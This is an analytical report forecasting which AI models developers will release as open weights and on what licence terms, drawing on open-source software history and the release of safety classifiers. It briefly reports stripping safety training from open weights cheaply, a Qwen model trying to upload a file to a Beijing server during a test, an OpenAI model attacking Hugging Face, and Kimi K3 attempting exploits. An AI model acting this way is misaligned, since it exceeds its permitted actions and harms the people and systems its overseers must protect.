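Intel and AMD regularly contribute changes to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, and every other user benefits. Nobel and colleagues use this example to argue that open weights don't support the same kind of contribution. An outsider can fine-tune a copy of a model but cannot offer the result as a small improvement for the developer to check and merge, because nobody can confidently predict how the change would affect the rest of the model.

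The publisher Tim O'Reilly notes that Unix attracted collaborators even though AT&T owned it, while OpenOffice, whose code was open but came as one large block, never built much of a community. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, adds that AT&T sold universities a Unix licence for $150 to $800 and let them modify the system for their own use. People could contribute to Unix because they had the source code and could work on a piece of it. A file of model weights is even harder to divide into pieces than OpenOffice was.

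An AI developer that closes its next model loses almost no free labour from outsiders. Losing that labour was already a small deterrent to relicensing software, because the owners' employees often wrote nearly all the code, so the lack of this deterrent in AI should change the forecast only slightly. The deterrent matters more for the few projects that publish their training data and code, such as Ai2's OLMo, because outsiders can improve the data or the code for the next version.

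### The last open version

Unlike the Apache License, some model licences are revocable. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points to the licence of Meta's Llama models, which explicitly reserves that right. Even so, the last open version of a model probably survives much as the last open version of a database does, because copies are already on private machines and the developer's legal control over them is uncertain.

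Model weights age faster than software, though. Better models arrive within months, and the old one lacks information about events after its training. Lambert describes weights as "very transient on average" but adds that they have a long shelf life, because many companies in 2026 still ran processes built on Llama 3, a model from 2024. A model stops competing with the best quite soon but may remain useful for years in tasks such as sorting invoices.

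Extending a released model is harder than extending forked software. A few engineers who fork a database can fix faults and add features from the first day. Nobel and colleagues argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Training compresses the data and loses much of it, so the weights don't reveal what went into the model. A real successor needs new pretraining, because fine-tuning only adjusts the existing model. Developers also have to repeat the fine-tuning when a better base model appears.

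Artzi explains that volunteers can't fill the gap because, although programmers can donate their time, training also needs hardware and electricity that somebody has to buy. Forking software is usually too expensive to be practical as well, Fontana said in the talk that Brockmeier reported. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to rule out nearly every volunteer project.

Users can also switch to a different developer's open model. RedMonk argues that users care more about whether a model is capable enough than whether it matches the best closed model, and that open-weight models became capable enough during 2026. If that is right, a developer that closes its next model has less hold over its users than a database company had, because sending requests to a new model is usually easier than moving a company's data to a new database.

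### A release that nobody can undo

Companies that relicensed their software mostly feared competitors. They seldom claimed to fear what users might do with the software, though Cal.com's security argument is a late exception. AI developers commonly fear misuse, and the nature of weights gives that fear some basis.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer repair or switch off the downloaded copies, monitor how people use them, or block people who abuse them. The signatories of the industry letter concede this, though they oppose a ban.

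Neither published code nor a published model can be recalled, but they differ in whether users will replace a flawed copy. When somebody finds a flaw in a database, the owner publishes a fix and most users install it, because the flaw endangers them. When the flaw is that a model will help to make a weapon, the people who want that help have a reason to keep the flawed copy. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. A developer's tests of the model it publishes therefore show little about the versions that will circulate later.

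A software company that had been too generous could put its next version under stricter terms and lose only some revenue. An AI developer that has released a model with a dangerous capability can't fix the problem by putting a stricter licence on the next one. Waiting is therefore valuable, because the developer can still publish a closed model next year. Developers should be more cautious as models become more capable, even if they have no commercial reason to keep them closed.

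### Risk beyond the existing substitutes

Defenders of open release answer that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, not by its danger in isolation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what is already within reach. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if a criminal can already download an equally capable one.

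Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but the company went ahead with it.

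Open models also help defenders. RedMonk recounts that when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face turned to closed models, which refused to help, and it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Lambert (2026) warns in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a broad restriction could leave defenders less prepared. Toh and Jain, who want the most capable models kept off the download sites, acknowledge that a 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

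A weakness of the argument is that someone has to decide what is already available, and Zhang notes that evaluators often lack a shared baseline. The baseline also moves, because each release that adds a small risk becomes an available substitute that developers can cite to justify the next. Small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one without any single developer having added much.

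The argument is more useful for predicting what developers will do than for proving that release is safe. A developer can publish a model about as capable as the best existing open one and reasonably say that the release changes little, but that defence fails for a more capable model. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed frontier and expects the gap to persist, which would give society that long to prepare for each new capability. If safety were the only concern, developers would therefore delay most models and permanently withhold only those with abilities that nobody wants in circulation. If a developer keeps a model closed long after equally capable ones are free to download, the reasons are probably commercial.

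### Which patterns carry over

| Pattern in the software record | Forecast for AI models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners restrict companies that host their product | Likely to carry over | Anyone with the hardware can sell access to published weights, though developers short of chips will often charge hosts instead of banning them |
| Investors push a company with an established product towards closing it | Likely to carry over | Venture-funded laboratories face the same demand for a return, and openness costs more than it earns at first |
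| Company-owned products become steadily less open | Likely to weaken | Chip makers, advertising companies and the Chinese state have their own reasons to pay for open models |
| The owner can close the next version whenever it likes | Likely to carry over | The developer needs no contributor's consent and usually keeps the training data |
| Owners publish the product and rely on licence terms to keep competitors out | Likely to weaken | Copyright may not cover weights, and contracts don't bind people who never agreed to them |
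| Fear of losing contributors restrains the owner | Likely to weaken | Outsiders can't add improvements to a developer's weights |
| The last open version stays in circulation | Likely to carry over | Private copies survive, whatever the licence says about revoking permission |
| Outsiders develop the last open version into a lasting rival | Likely to weaken | A true successor needs new pretraining, and users can switch to another developer's model |
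| The owner can repair published copies by issuing updates | Likely to reverse | People who misuse a model will refuse the update, so only a hosted model can be reliably repaired |
| Owners rarely give public safety as a reason for closing | Likely to reverse | A release can't be undone, and safety also makes a respectable reason for a commercial decision |

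## Forecasting which models are opened and on what terms

If AI developers behave like open core software companies, they will give away their smaller models to win users, but keep the weights of their strongest model private and sell access to it. Once the product is established, they will also tighten the terms on whatever they still publish. Releases since January 2025 have mostly fit the forecast for smaller models and have fit the forecast for the strongest model about half the time. Terms have tightened at some companies and loosened at others.

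### Why a developer would split its product line

A developer that publishes a model loses some paying customers but gains users, outside tools and attention. Publishing a small model loses little revenue, since anyone with a good laptop can run it and few of those people would have paid much for access. A flagship earns the most from paying customers, and very few outsiders can run it themselves. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Publishing a file that large mostly helps cloud companies that want to sell the same model.

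Companies that host open-weight models compete on price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models available for 70% to 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Suppose a flagship model brings its developer $100 million a year in revenue. The developer then publishes the weights, the price falls by 80%, and rival hosts take half the customers. If usage stays the same, customers spend $20 million a year and the developer gets $10 million of it. Usage would have to grow tenfold to restore the original revenue.

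A developer has much less reason to keep its flagship closed if its licence entitles it to a share of hosts' revenue. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of revenue in some of its agreements over Kimi K3. Hosts that owe such a share have less room to undercut the developer, and most of K3's first hosts charged Moonshot's own price. In the same example, customers would still spend $100 million. The developer would receive $50 million of it directly and $15 million through the hosts. Usage would need to grow by only about half to make up the lost revenue, and the hosts would pay for the computers that serve their share of that usage.

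A company's market position also affects whether it opens a model. A company whose best model trails its rivals' loses little by publishing it, because customers who want the best already buy elsewhere. Björkegren's list of 47 major releases up to August 2025 has 23 open models and 24 closed ones, and the open ones tended to be further behind the best model of their day. OpenAI published its first language model, released the second in stages and withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its later flagships, citing the risk of harm. Björkegren notes that other observers pointed out that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful.

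Jamison and Yu's finding that openness initially costs more than it earns fits this account. A developer that treats openness as an investment has less reason to keep investing once it has attracted customers.

### Alibaba

Alibaba is the best test case because it publishes small models and sells large ones under the same name, Qwen. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the company says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, with over 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivative models.

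Alibaba's smaller models have followed the forecast closely. Qwen's public release log lists eight Qwen3.5 models in February and March 2026, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and two Qwen3.6 models of 27 and 35 billion parameters in April. It lists no Qwen3.7 weights of any size. Qwen3-Omni, which handles sound and video as well as text, came out under the Apache License in September 2025. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed and began charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. In *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the education company DeepLearning.AI notes that these changes followed turnover in the Qwen team's leadership and infers that Alibaba now wants revenue from its best models more than reach.

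The same article dates the closing of Alibaba's top models to late 2025. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had been open. Both accounts are misleading about the Max line. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba had offered Max models only through an API until August 2026, and Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8 confirms that no Max-class model had been open before. Qwen2.5-Max was already closed in January 2025. The confusion probably arose because the largest Qwen3 model in April 2025, with 235 billion parameters, had an Apache licence, and the closed Qwen3-Max followed in September.

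Alibaba had always kept its Max line closed except for one open release, so a forecaster who believed these reports would wrongly conclude that the company was closing its flagships step by step.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and published it on 12 August. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it ranked fifth overall and second among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from an independent testing firm. Lv says Alibaba gave up some API income for influence because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had won customers with cheap open models.

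Even then, Alibaba kept some features for its hosted version. The downloadable version reads only text and must reason at length before every answer. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer faster by skipping that reasoning, has a longer default context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and includes built-in tools. A company with enough hardware can run the free version indefinitely, but it has to use Alibaba's hosted version to get the other features, much as Larder's forty-branch restaurant chain has to buy Pro.

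The licence was new as well. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that two kinds of business need a separate agreement once their total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. One sells access to models, which the licence defines broadly enough to include fine-tuning services. The other sells an "AI Work Assistant", a category that includes Alibaba's own QwenWork. The clause on assistants resembles HashiCorp's restriction on competitors, except that a competitor can pay for an exemption.

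The licence's terms were the most generous Alibaba had ever offered for the Max tier. Forkast presents the licence as a departure from Alibaba's earlier use of Apache 2.0, which is true of the Qwen brand as a whole. Two days later, Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under the Apache License.

Alibaba again withheld the weights of its top model when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, but it promised smaller versions soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026) reports that the first of these came out under the Apache License on 4 December. It scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best result for a model of its size, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 in October. Artificial Analysis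 revises its index from time to time, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable, but the open part of the Qwen4 line is plainly far from the frontier.

Alibaba's reasons for closing the line again are harder to find than its reasons for opening it. A strong open rival may have pushed it to publish in August, but it had one in November too. Moonshot had just published K3.1 Pro, which beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Closing didn't bring a higher price either. Alibaba charged $7.50 per million output tokens (the units of text a model produces) for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, $6 for the open Qwen3.8-Max and $4.50 for the closed Qwen4-Max. Bad publicity may have been a reason. In October the AI company Cohere said that another open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test, but people worried by that would probably be about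 as worried by a hosted Chinese service.

The simplest reading is that August was an exception, probably a response to Kimi K3, and that Alibaba has gone back to keeping its Max models closed. It opened one of the six Max generations since January 2025 (2.5, 3, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 4). Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gives a (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25%, chance that Alibaba will open the next Max model.

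### The terms other developers set

Moonshot has published every flagship in its Kimi line since K2, and its licence has become stricter. Moonshot AI (2025) added one condition to the permissive MIT licence for K2, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. It kept that condition for K3 and added the clause on hosts.

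The new clause is broader than its purpose requires. A hosting company above the $20 million threshold needs an agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", including uses unrelated to hosting. A regional cloud provider with $25 million in revenue, of which $200,000 comes from hosted models, must negotiate even if it only wants to use K3 to answer its own customers' emails. An insurer with $2 billion in revenue and no hosting business can use K3 to process claims without an agreement.

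MiniMax, another Chinese startup, went further. It released its M2 model under the MIT licence in October 2025, but by M2.7, in 2026, commercial users needed written permission, and the licence counted paid products, commercial API use and any deployment of a fine-tuned version as commercial, according to the developer site BestHub. Terms like these make the published weights close to a free trial. Users disagreed about whether a programmer who runs M2.7 privately to write code for work also needs permission.

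DeepSeek and the French company Mistral instead moved to more permissive licences. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 under its own licence, which restricted some uses, and then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence. Mistral limited Large 2 to research and non-commercial use in 2024 and released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

American companies with paid flagship models have mostly acted as forecast. Google publishes its Gemma models and sells Gemini, and OpenAI does the same with gpt-oss and GPT-5. Meta was the exception for years. It released its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the model leaked within days, and Meta made Llama 2 openly downloadable that July. In April 2026 it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, with closed weights.

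### Scoring the forecast

The table covers 17 flagship models. Each was its developer's strongest general model at the time, or close to it. For each one, the table scores the forecast that the developer would withhold the weights.

| Flagship | Date | What the developer did with the weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Published, MIT licence | Wrong |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Withheld | Right |
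| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Withheld, published the smaller Gemma 3 | Right |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Published two sizes under its own licence, withheld the largest | Wrong |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Withheld | Right |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Published, large products must display its name | Wrong |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Withheld, published the smaller gpt-oss | Right |
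| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Withheld | Right |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Published, Apache 2.0 | Wrong |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Published, Apache 2.0 | Wrong |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2026 | Published, commercial use needs permission | Wrong |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld | Right |
| Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Withheld | Right |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Published, larger hosting companies need an agreement | Wrong |
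| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published without image input, larger hosts need an agreement | Wrong |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Published | Wrong |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Withheld | Right |

The forecast was right 8 times out of 17, no better than a coin toss. Adding every version of GPT, Gemini and Claude would raise the score considerably, and counting Llama 4 as a success, because Meta held back the largest size, would raise it by one. The breakdown by company depends less on such choices. The forecast was right for three of the four American flagships, four of Alibaba's six models and one of Mistral's two, but wrong for all five from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

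These three are young companies, and Riehle's theory predicts restrictions only after a product has gained users. Moonshot and MiniMax fit that pattern. They published their flagships from the start and added restrictions within about a year, compared with nine years for MongoDB. They resemble the companies in the relicensing table, whereas Google and OpenAI resemble the open core companies, so a single forecast for both groups was bound to do badly.

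Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is still hard to explain, because a company that no longer trails its rivals by much should have the most to gain from closing its models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. No model with open or promised weights had come so close to the top. Moonshot still released the weights as promised (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Its shortage of chips may explain the decision, and so may the charge on companies that host the model.

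If the charge is the reason, flagships under plain open source licences should become rarer. R1, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3.5 had such licences, but all three came out before Moonshot introduced its charge in July 2026. Alibaba copied the idea within weeks. A new flagship under Apache 2.0 from a developer that sells its own hosting would count against this prediction, particularly if the developer had enough chips to serve its customers.

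Laplace's rule gives a starting probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the next flagship from one of the three Chinese startups will be open. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a probability below 5% seems reasonable, since none of them has openly released a flagship since GPT-3. Meta is harder to forecast because it has changed course once and may do so again, and its advertising income means it doesn't need to sell access to its models.

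### What European law rewards

The EU's AI Act makes the open core split slightly more attractive. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from this if the model's licence is free and open source and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

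The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude from the exemption any licence that forbids commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The terms of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M2.7 would probably not qualify. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Models with trillions of parameters, such as K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, are very likely above that line. Their developers would have lost the exemption whatever licence they chose, so charging hosts made no difference under this rule.

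A small model under Apache 2.0 keeps the exemption, but mid-sized models are harder to classify. Constantin (2026) writes in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, may not qualify. If Alibaba cared much about the exemption, it could have used Apache 2.0 for that model too. The exemption saves some paperwork and seems unlikely to decide many releases.

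### The American debate of July 2026

The American government's threats could matter more, because they were aimed at large Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation.

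Microsoft published the industry letter on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic the only major American laboratory not to have signed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Constantin finds this ironic because Anthropic had itself made much the same argument as the letter in June, when Washington had forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

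Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). He asked instead for export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

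A testing rule that treated open and hosted models alike would still burden open ones more, just as MongoDB's licence set the same terms for everyone but had unequal effects. Developers can submit a hosted model with its safety classifiers, but a fair test of published weights has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. A rule like Amodei's would probably lead developers to keep their most capable models closed, even without banning anything.

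The letter is weak evidence about what its signatories will publish. OpenAI and Google signed it while selling closed flagships, and Meta signed three months after closing its own. An American company gives up little by defending other people's right to publish, and the free models are useful to its engineers and customers.

The threats did not stop the Chinese releases. Moonshot published K3 on 27 July, during the argument, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max two weeks later. Forkast suggests that Alibaba wanted to release the weights before regulation tightened. That would be sensible, since sanctions can cut off a hosted service but can't recall downloaded weights. Sanctions would do more damage to the fees charged to hosts, because those depend on contracts with cloud companies, and American companies would probably have to stop paying. Moonshot and Alibaba would then have less reason to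 publish their next flagship models, so a sanctions order should lower a forecaster's estimate of the probability that they will.

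## Forecasting which safety-relevant parts are withheld

A developer that publishes a model must also decide what to publish with it. Open core companies have faced a similar choice about security features for years. GitLab wrote down its rule for this, and Elastic changed its policy in 2019 after attacks on its users and a challenge from Amazon.

### GitLab's buyer rule

GitLab makes software that teams use to store, review and release code. It gives away a basic edition under the MIT licence and earns almost all its revenue from subscriptions to paid tiers. GitLab explains in its public handbook that it decides where each feature goes by asking who cares about it most. If the likely buyer is an individual programmer, the feature is open source. Otherwise it goes into a paid tier, whose code people can read but not freely use.

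GitLab (2020) matched its four tiers to four kinds of buyer. The free tier was for individual programmers, and the other three were for managers, directors and executives, because more expensive plans need approval from more senior people. By this rule, a tool that checks one programmer's code would be free, and a dashboard that shows an executive which departments follow the security policy would be paid. The rule does not depend on how much harm users might suffer without a feature.

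GitLab also promises to publish all its tests for open features, never to move an open feature to a paid tier, and never to delay a feature's release in the open edition by a fixed period. But a feature may still leave the open edition when the company merges it with features from other tiers, and the hosted service may have usage limits that the open edition doesn't.

In March 2020 GitLab announced that 18 paid features belonged in the free edition. It had never checked many of its older features against its own rule for placing them, and it found these 18 in the wrong place when it reviewed every tier. Most were conveniences, such as linking related tasks. The only one listed under security let users restrict which parts of an application may communicate with each other. GitLab had not yet moved the code, and it invited outsiders to help.

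### Access control in Elasticsearch

Elastic gave away its search engine, Elasticsearch, and sold access control as an add-on, first as Shield and later in a bundle called X-Pack. The free version had no logins or permissions by default, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Unless the administrator blocked access some other way, anyone who could reach a server over the internet could read and delete its data.

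In January 2017 attackers replaced the data in thousands of databases with ransom notes, asking Elasticsearch users for 0.2 bitcoin each. IBTimes UK's *MongoDB hackers set sights on ElasticSearch servers with widespread ransomware attacks* quotes a count of 35,000 exposed Elasticsearch servers, most of them on Amazon's cloud. The attacks didn't depend on a fault in one release. Sophos' *Unsecured Elasticsearch Data Replaced with Ransom Note* reports that Secureworks researchers found similar notes in databases that ran various versions and required no login.

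In *Protecting Against Attacks that Hold Your Data for Ransom*, Elastic responded that the attackers had used no flaw in the product, that proper configuration would have stopped them, and that X-Pack already protected customers of its hosted service. In the company's forum thread *Ransom attack on Elasticsearch cluster?*, one user thought it was a shame that Elastic treated security as optional, and another participant confirmed that X-Pack's security was a commercial product. A careful administrator could have kept the attackers out, as Elastic said, but the simplest protection cost money.

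In 2018 Elastic published X-Pack's code under its own source-available licence, so anyone could read it. The company's *The Opening of X-Pack* explains that some features, such as monitoring, were free to use, but security features, including access controls, still required a paid subscription.

In March 2019, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched Open Distro for Elasticsearch, a free alternative that combined the open source engine with extra features, all under the Apache License. Techzine's *AWS launches ‘feature-rich’ version of Elasticsearch* lists encrypted traffic, user authentication and detailed role-based permissions among these features, and notes that Elastic reserved such features for paying customers. The announcement of the first release, *Open Distro for Elasticsearch 0.7.0 is now available*, put security first among the critical features that open source Elasticsearch lacked.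 AWS said the project was not a fork and that it would keep sending improvements to Elastic's version.

Amazon and Elastic also quarrelled over which code was free and which was paid. Adrian Cockcroft, an Amazon executive, complained that Elastic had mixed proprietary code into the open project, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Addresses Open Source Controversy with Launch of Open Distro for Elasticsearch* (2019). Amazon had developed its security features with floragunn, a small company whose Search Guard product competed with Elastic's paid security. Elastic sued floragunn for copyright infringement. Amazon replied in *Launching Open Distro for Elasticsearch security features on Amazon Elasticsearch Service* that its own review had found no basis for the claim.

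In May 2019 Elastic made its core security features free. Users of the basic edition could now encrypt network traffic, create user accounts and set permissions for each role. Single sign-on, connections to a company's staff directory, and permissions for individual documents and fields remained paid. Help Net Security's *Core Elastic Stack security features now available to all users* also lists encryption of stored data as a paid feature. The newly free features were not open source, because they remained under Elastic's own licence.

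Elastic said it stopped charging for security features so that everyone could run a secure system. The timing suggests that competition from Amazon mattered more than the ransom attacks, since Elastic kept charging for more than two years after the attacks but stopped about two months after Amazon offered the same protection for free. Exposed servers were still leaking data in the months before the change, so embarrassment may also have contributed.

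The new boundary fits GitLab's rule well. Someone who runs a single server needs a password, but only a large organisation needs single sign-on for thousands of employees. Cal.com made a similar split in 2026, when it removed the login controls that large customers want from its reduced public edition.

### Two predictions for AI models

If AI developers follow the software companies, they will withhold what large customers pay for. A bank that runs a chatbot will pay for classifiers that block embarrassing answers, logs that show who asked what, and documents for its auditors. It has no use for base weights and won't pay to learn whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. The buyer prediction is that developers will withhold their classifiers, monitoring tools and compliance tools, but readily publish base weights and hazard evaluations.

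Developers may instead withhold what makes misuse easier, because nobody can recall a published model. A base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a detailed hazard evaluation could show a criminal where a model is most useful. A classifier mostly prevents harm, so there is little reason to hide it. If preventing misuse is the motive, developers would withhold base weights and detailed hazard evaluations and publish their classifiers.

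The predictions are nearly opposite, so the record can help show which fits better. The cases are OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3.1 Pro, and OLMo 3 from the nonprofit Ai2, which publishes nearly everything.

### Base weights

The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database, lists which parts of each model the public can obtain. In August 2026 it listed a separate base model for Gemma 3, Llama 4, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. It listed the base as "unspecified" for gpt-oss, Qwen and Kimi K2.5.

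"Unspecified" doesn't always mean that a developer has withheld something. Alibaba, which has a single entry for the whole Qwen family, published base versions of its smaller Qwen3 models, though not of the largest. Moonshot published a base version of Kimi K2 in July 2025. OpenAI clearly did withhold base weights. It released only tuned versions, so the link for base weights in the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry leads to the same files as the tuned model.

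Four of the seven developers published their base weights, two published some, and one published none. This favours the buyer prediction, but a more careful version of the misuse argument could also explain it. Users can weaken the safety tuning in any weights they download, so a base model gives a determined attacker little that the tuned model doesn't.

OpenAI's conduct fits the misuse prediction best. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI's testers imitated a well-funded attacker. They rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. OpenAI concluded that even these versions didn't reach the level its safety policy calls "High" capability, but it did not release them or any other version of gpt-oss that lacked safety training or had unlearned it. An outside researcher who wants to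 repeat the hazard tests has to build such a version first.

### Safety-tuning data and methods

OpenAI names the methods it used to tune gpt-oss but doesn't publish the training examples. One method is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Another teaches the model to obey the operator's instructions over the user's when they conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says the process resembled the one for o4-mini, a closed model. A researcher can learn from this roughly what OpenAI did but not which requests it taught the model to refuse.

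Moonshot has been open about its engineering but not its data. *Kimi K2* (2025) outlines a pipeline that generates practice tasks for the model, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. With K3, Moonshot also published parts of its training infrastructure, listed in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release the datasets, so nobody can reproduce the model from scratch.

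The other commercial developers have also withheld their tuning data. The European Open Source AI Index criticizes Meta for calling Llama open source when very little of it is open except the weights, "the most inscrutable component". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sixteen can't include the Swiss Apertus models, because the same report praises the Swiss consortium for publishing all its data.

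OLMo 3 is the exception among the seven because Ai2 released it with Dolci, the dataset it used for tuning. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the OLMo family 89 on its openness index, the highest score when the index launched. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which also come with tuning datasets, scored 67. Ai2 is a nonprofit and Nvidia sells chips, so neither loses much if someone else trains a rival model on the data.

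Neither prediction explains this pattern well. Customers don't buy tuning data, so the buyer prediction implies that developers would publish it. The misuse prediction explains why a company would withhold thousands of dangerous requests, but not why it would withhold mathematics and coding exercises. Solaiman's distinction from the start of the report fits better, because tuning data helps competitors rebuild a model. Publishing the data could also lead to lawsuits from people whose work it contains.

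The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), disclosure improved in the 2024 edition but declined again in the 2025 edition, with persistent gaps on data and computing. The index covers both open and closed developers, so the decline doesn't show that open releases became less informative.

Such scores can mislead a forecaster in two ways. *What Carries Forward?* notes that fully open models score higher partly because the same published materials determine both their category and their score. Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, an updated model gets credit only for disclosures about the update itself, unless the developer declares which parts are unchanged. A company that forgets this declaration could look more secretive without having withdrawn anything.

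### Safety classifiers and monitoring

On a hosted service, the developer's server runs each prompt through a safety classifier before the model answers, and can run the answer through it before the user sees it. The weights file contains only the main model and no code that calls the classifier.

Publishing the classifier as a separate download only partly solves this, because each host has to install it, pay to run it, and decide how strict to make it. A careful company will probably do so, but someone who wants help with a crime will leave it out.

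OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some companies will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as a pair of open-weight safety reasoning models built on gpt-oss. The models judge whether text breaks a policy the user writes. Meta published Llama Guard 4 in the same month as Llama 4. Google released ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, with Gemma 3, and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. Ai2 had already published its WildGuard classifier and the data behind it. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no well-known equivalent.

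The buyer prediction is therefore wrong about classifiers themselves, since four commercial developers released one for free. It is more accurate about the complete protection these companies run on their own services. Elastic was in a similar position after May 2019, when its basic security features were free and large customers paid for the system around them. AI developers moved faster than Elastic, perhaps because a free classifier also makes their open models easier to defend in public.

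Government tests of Kimi K3 show how much the system around a model matters. The closed American models in the comparison were tested without their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. When an outside company hosts K3, users get system-level safeguards only if that company adds them.

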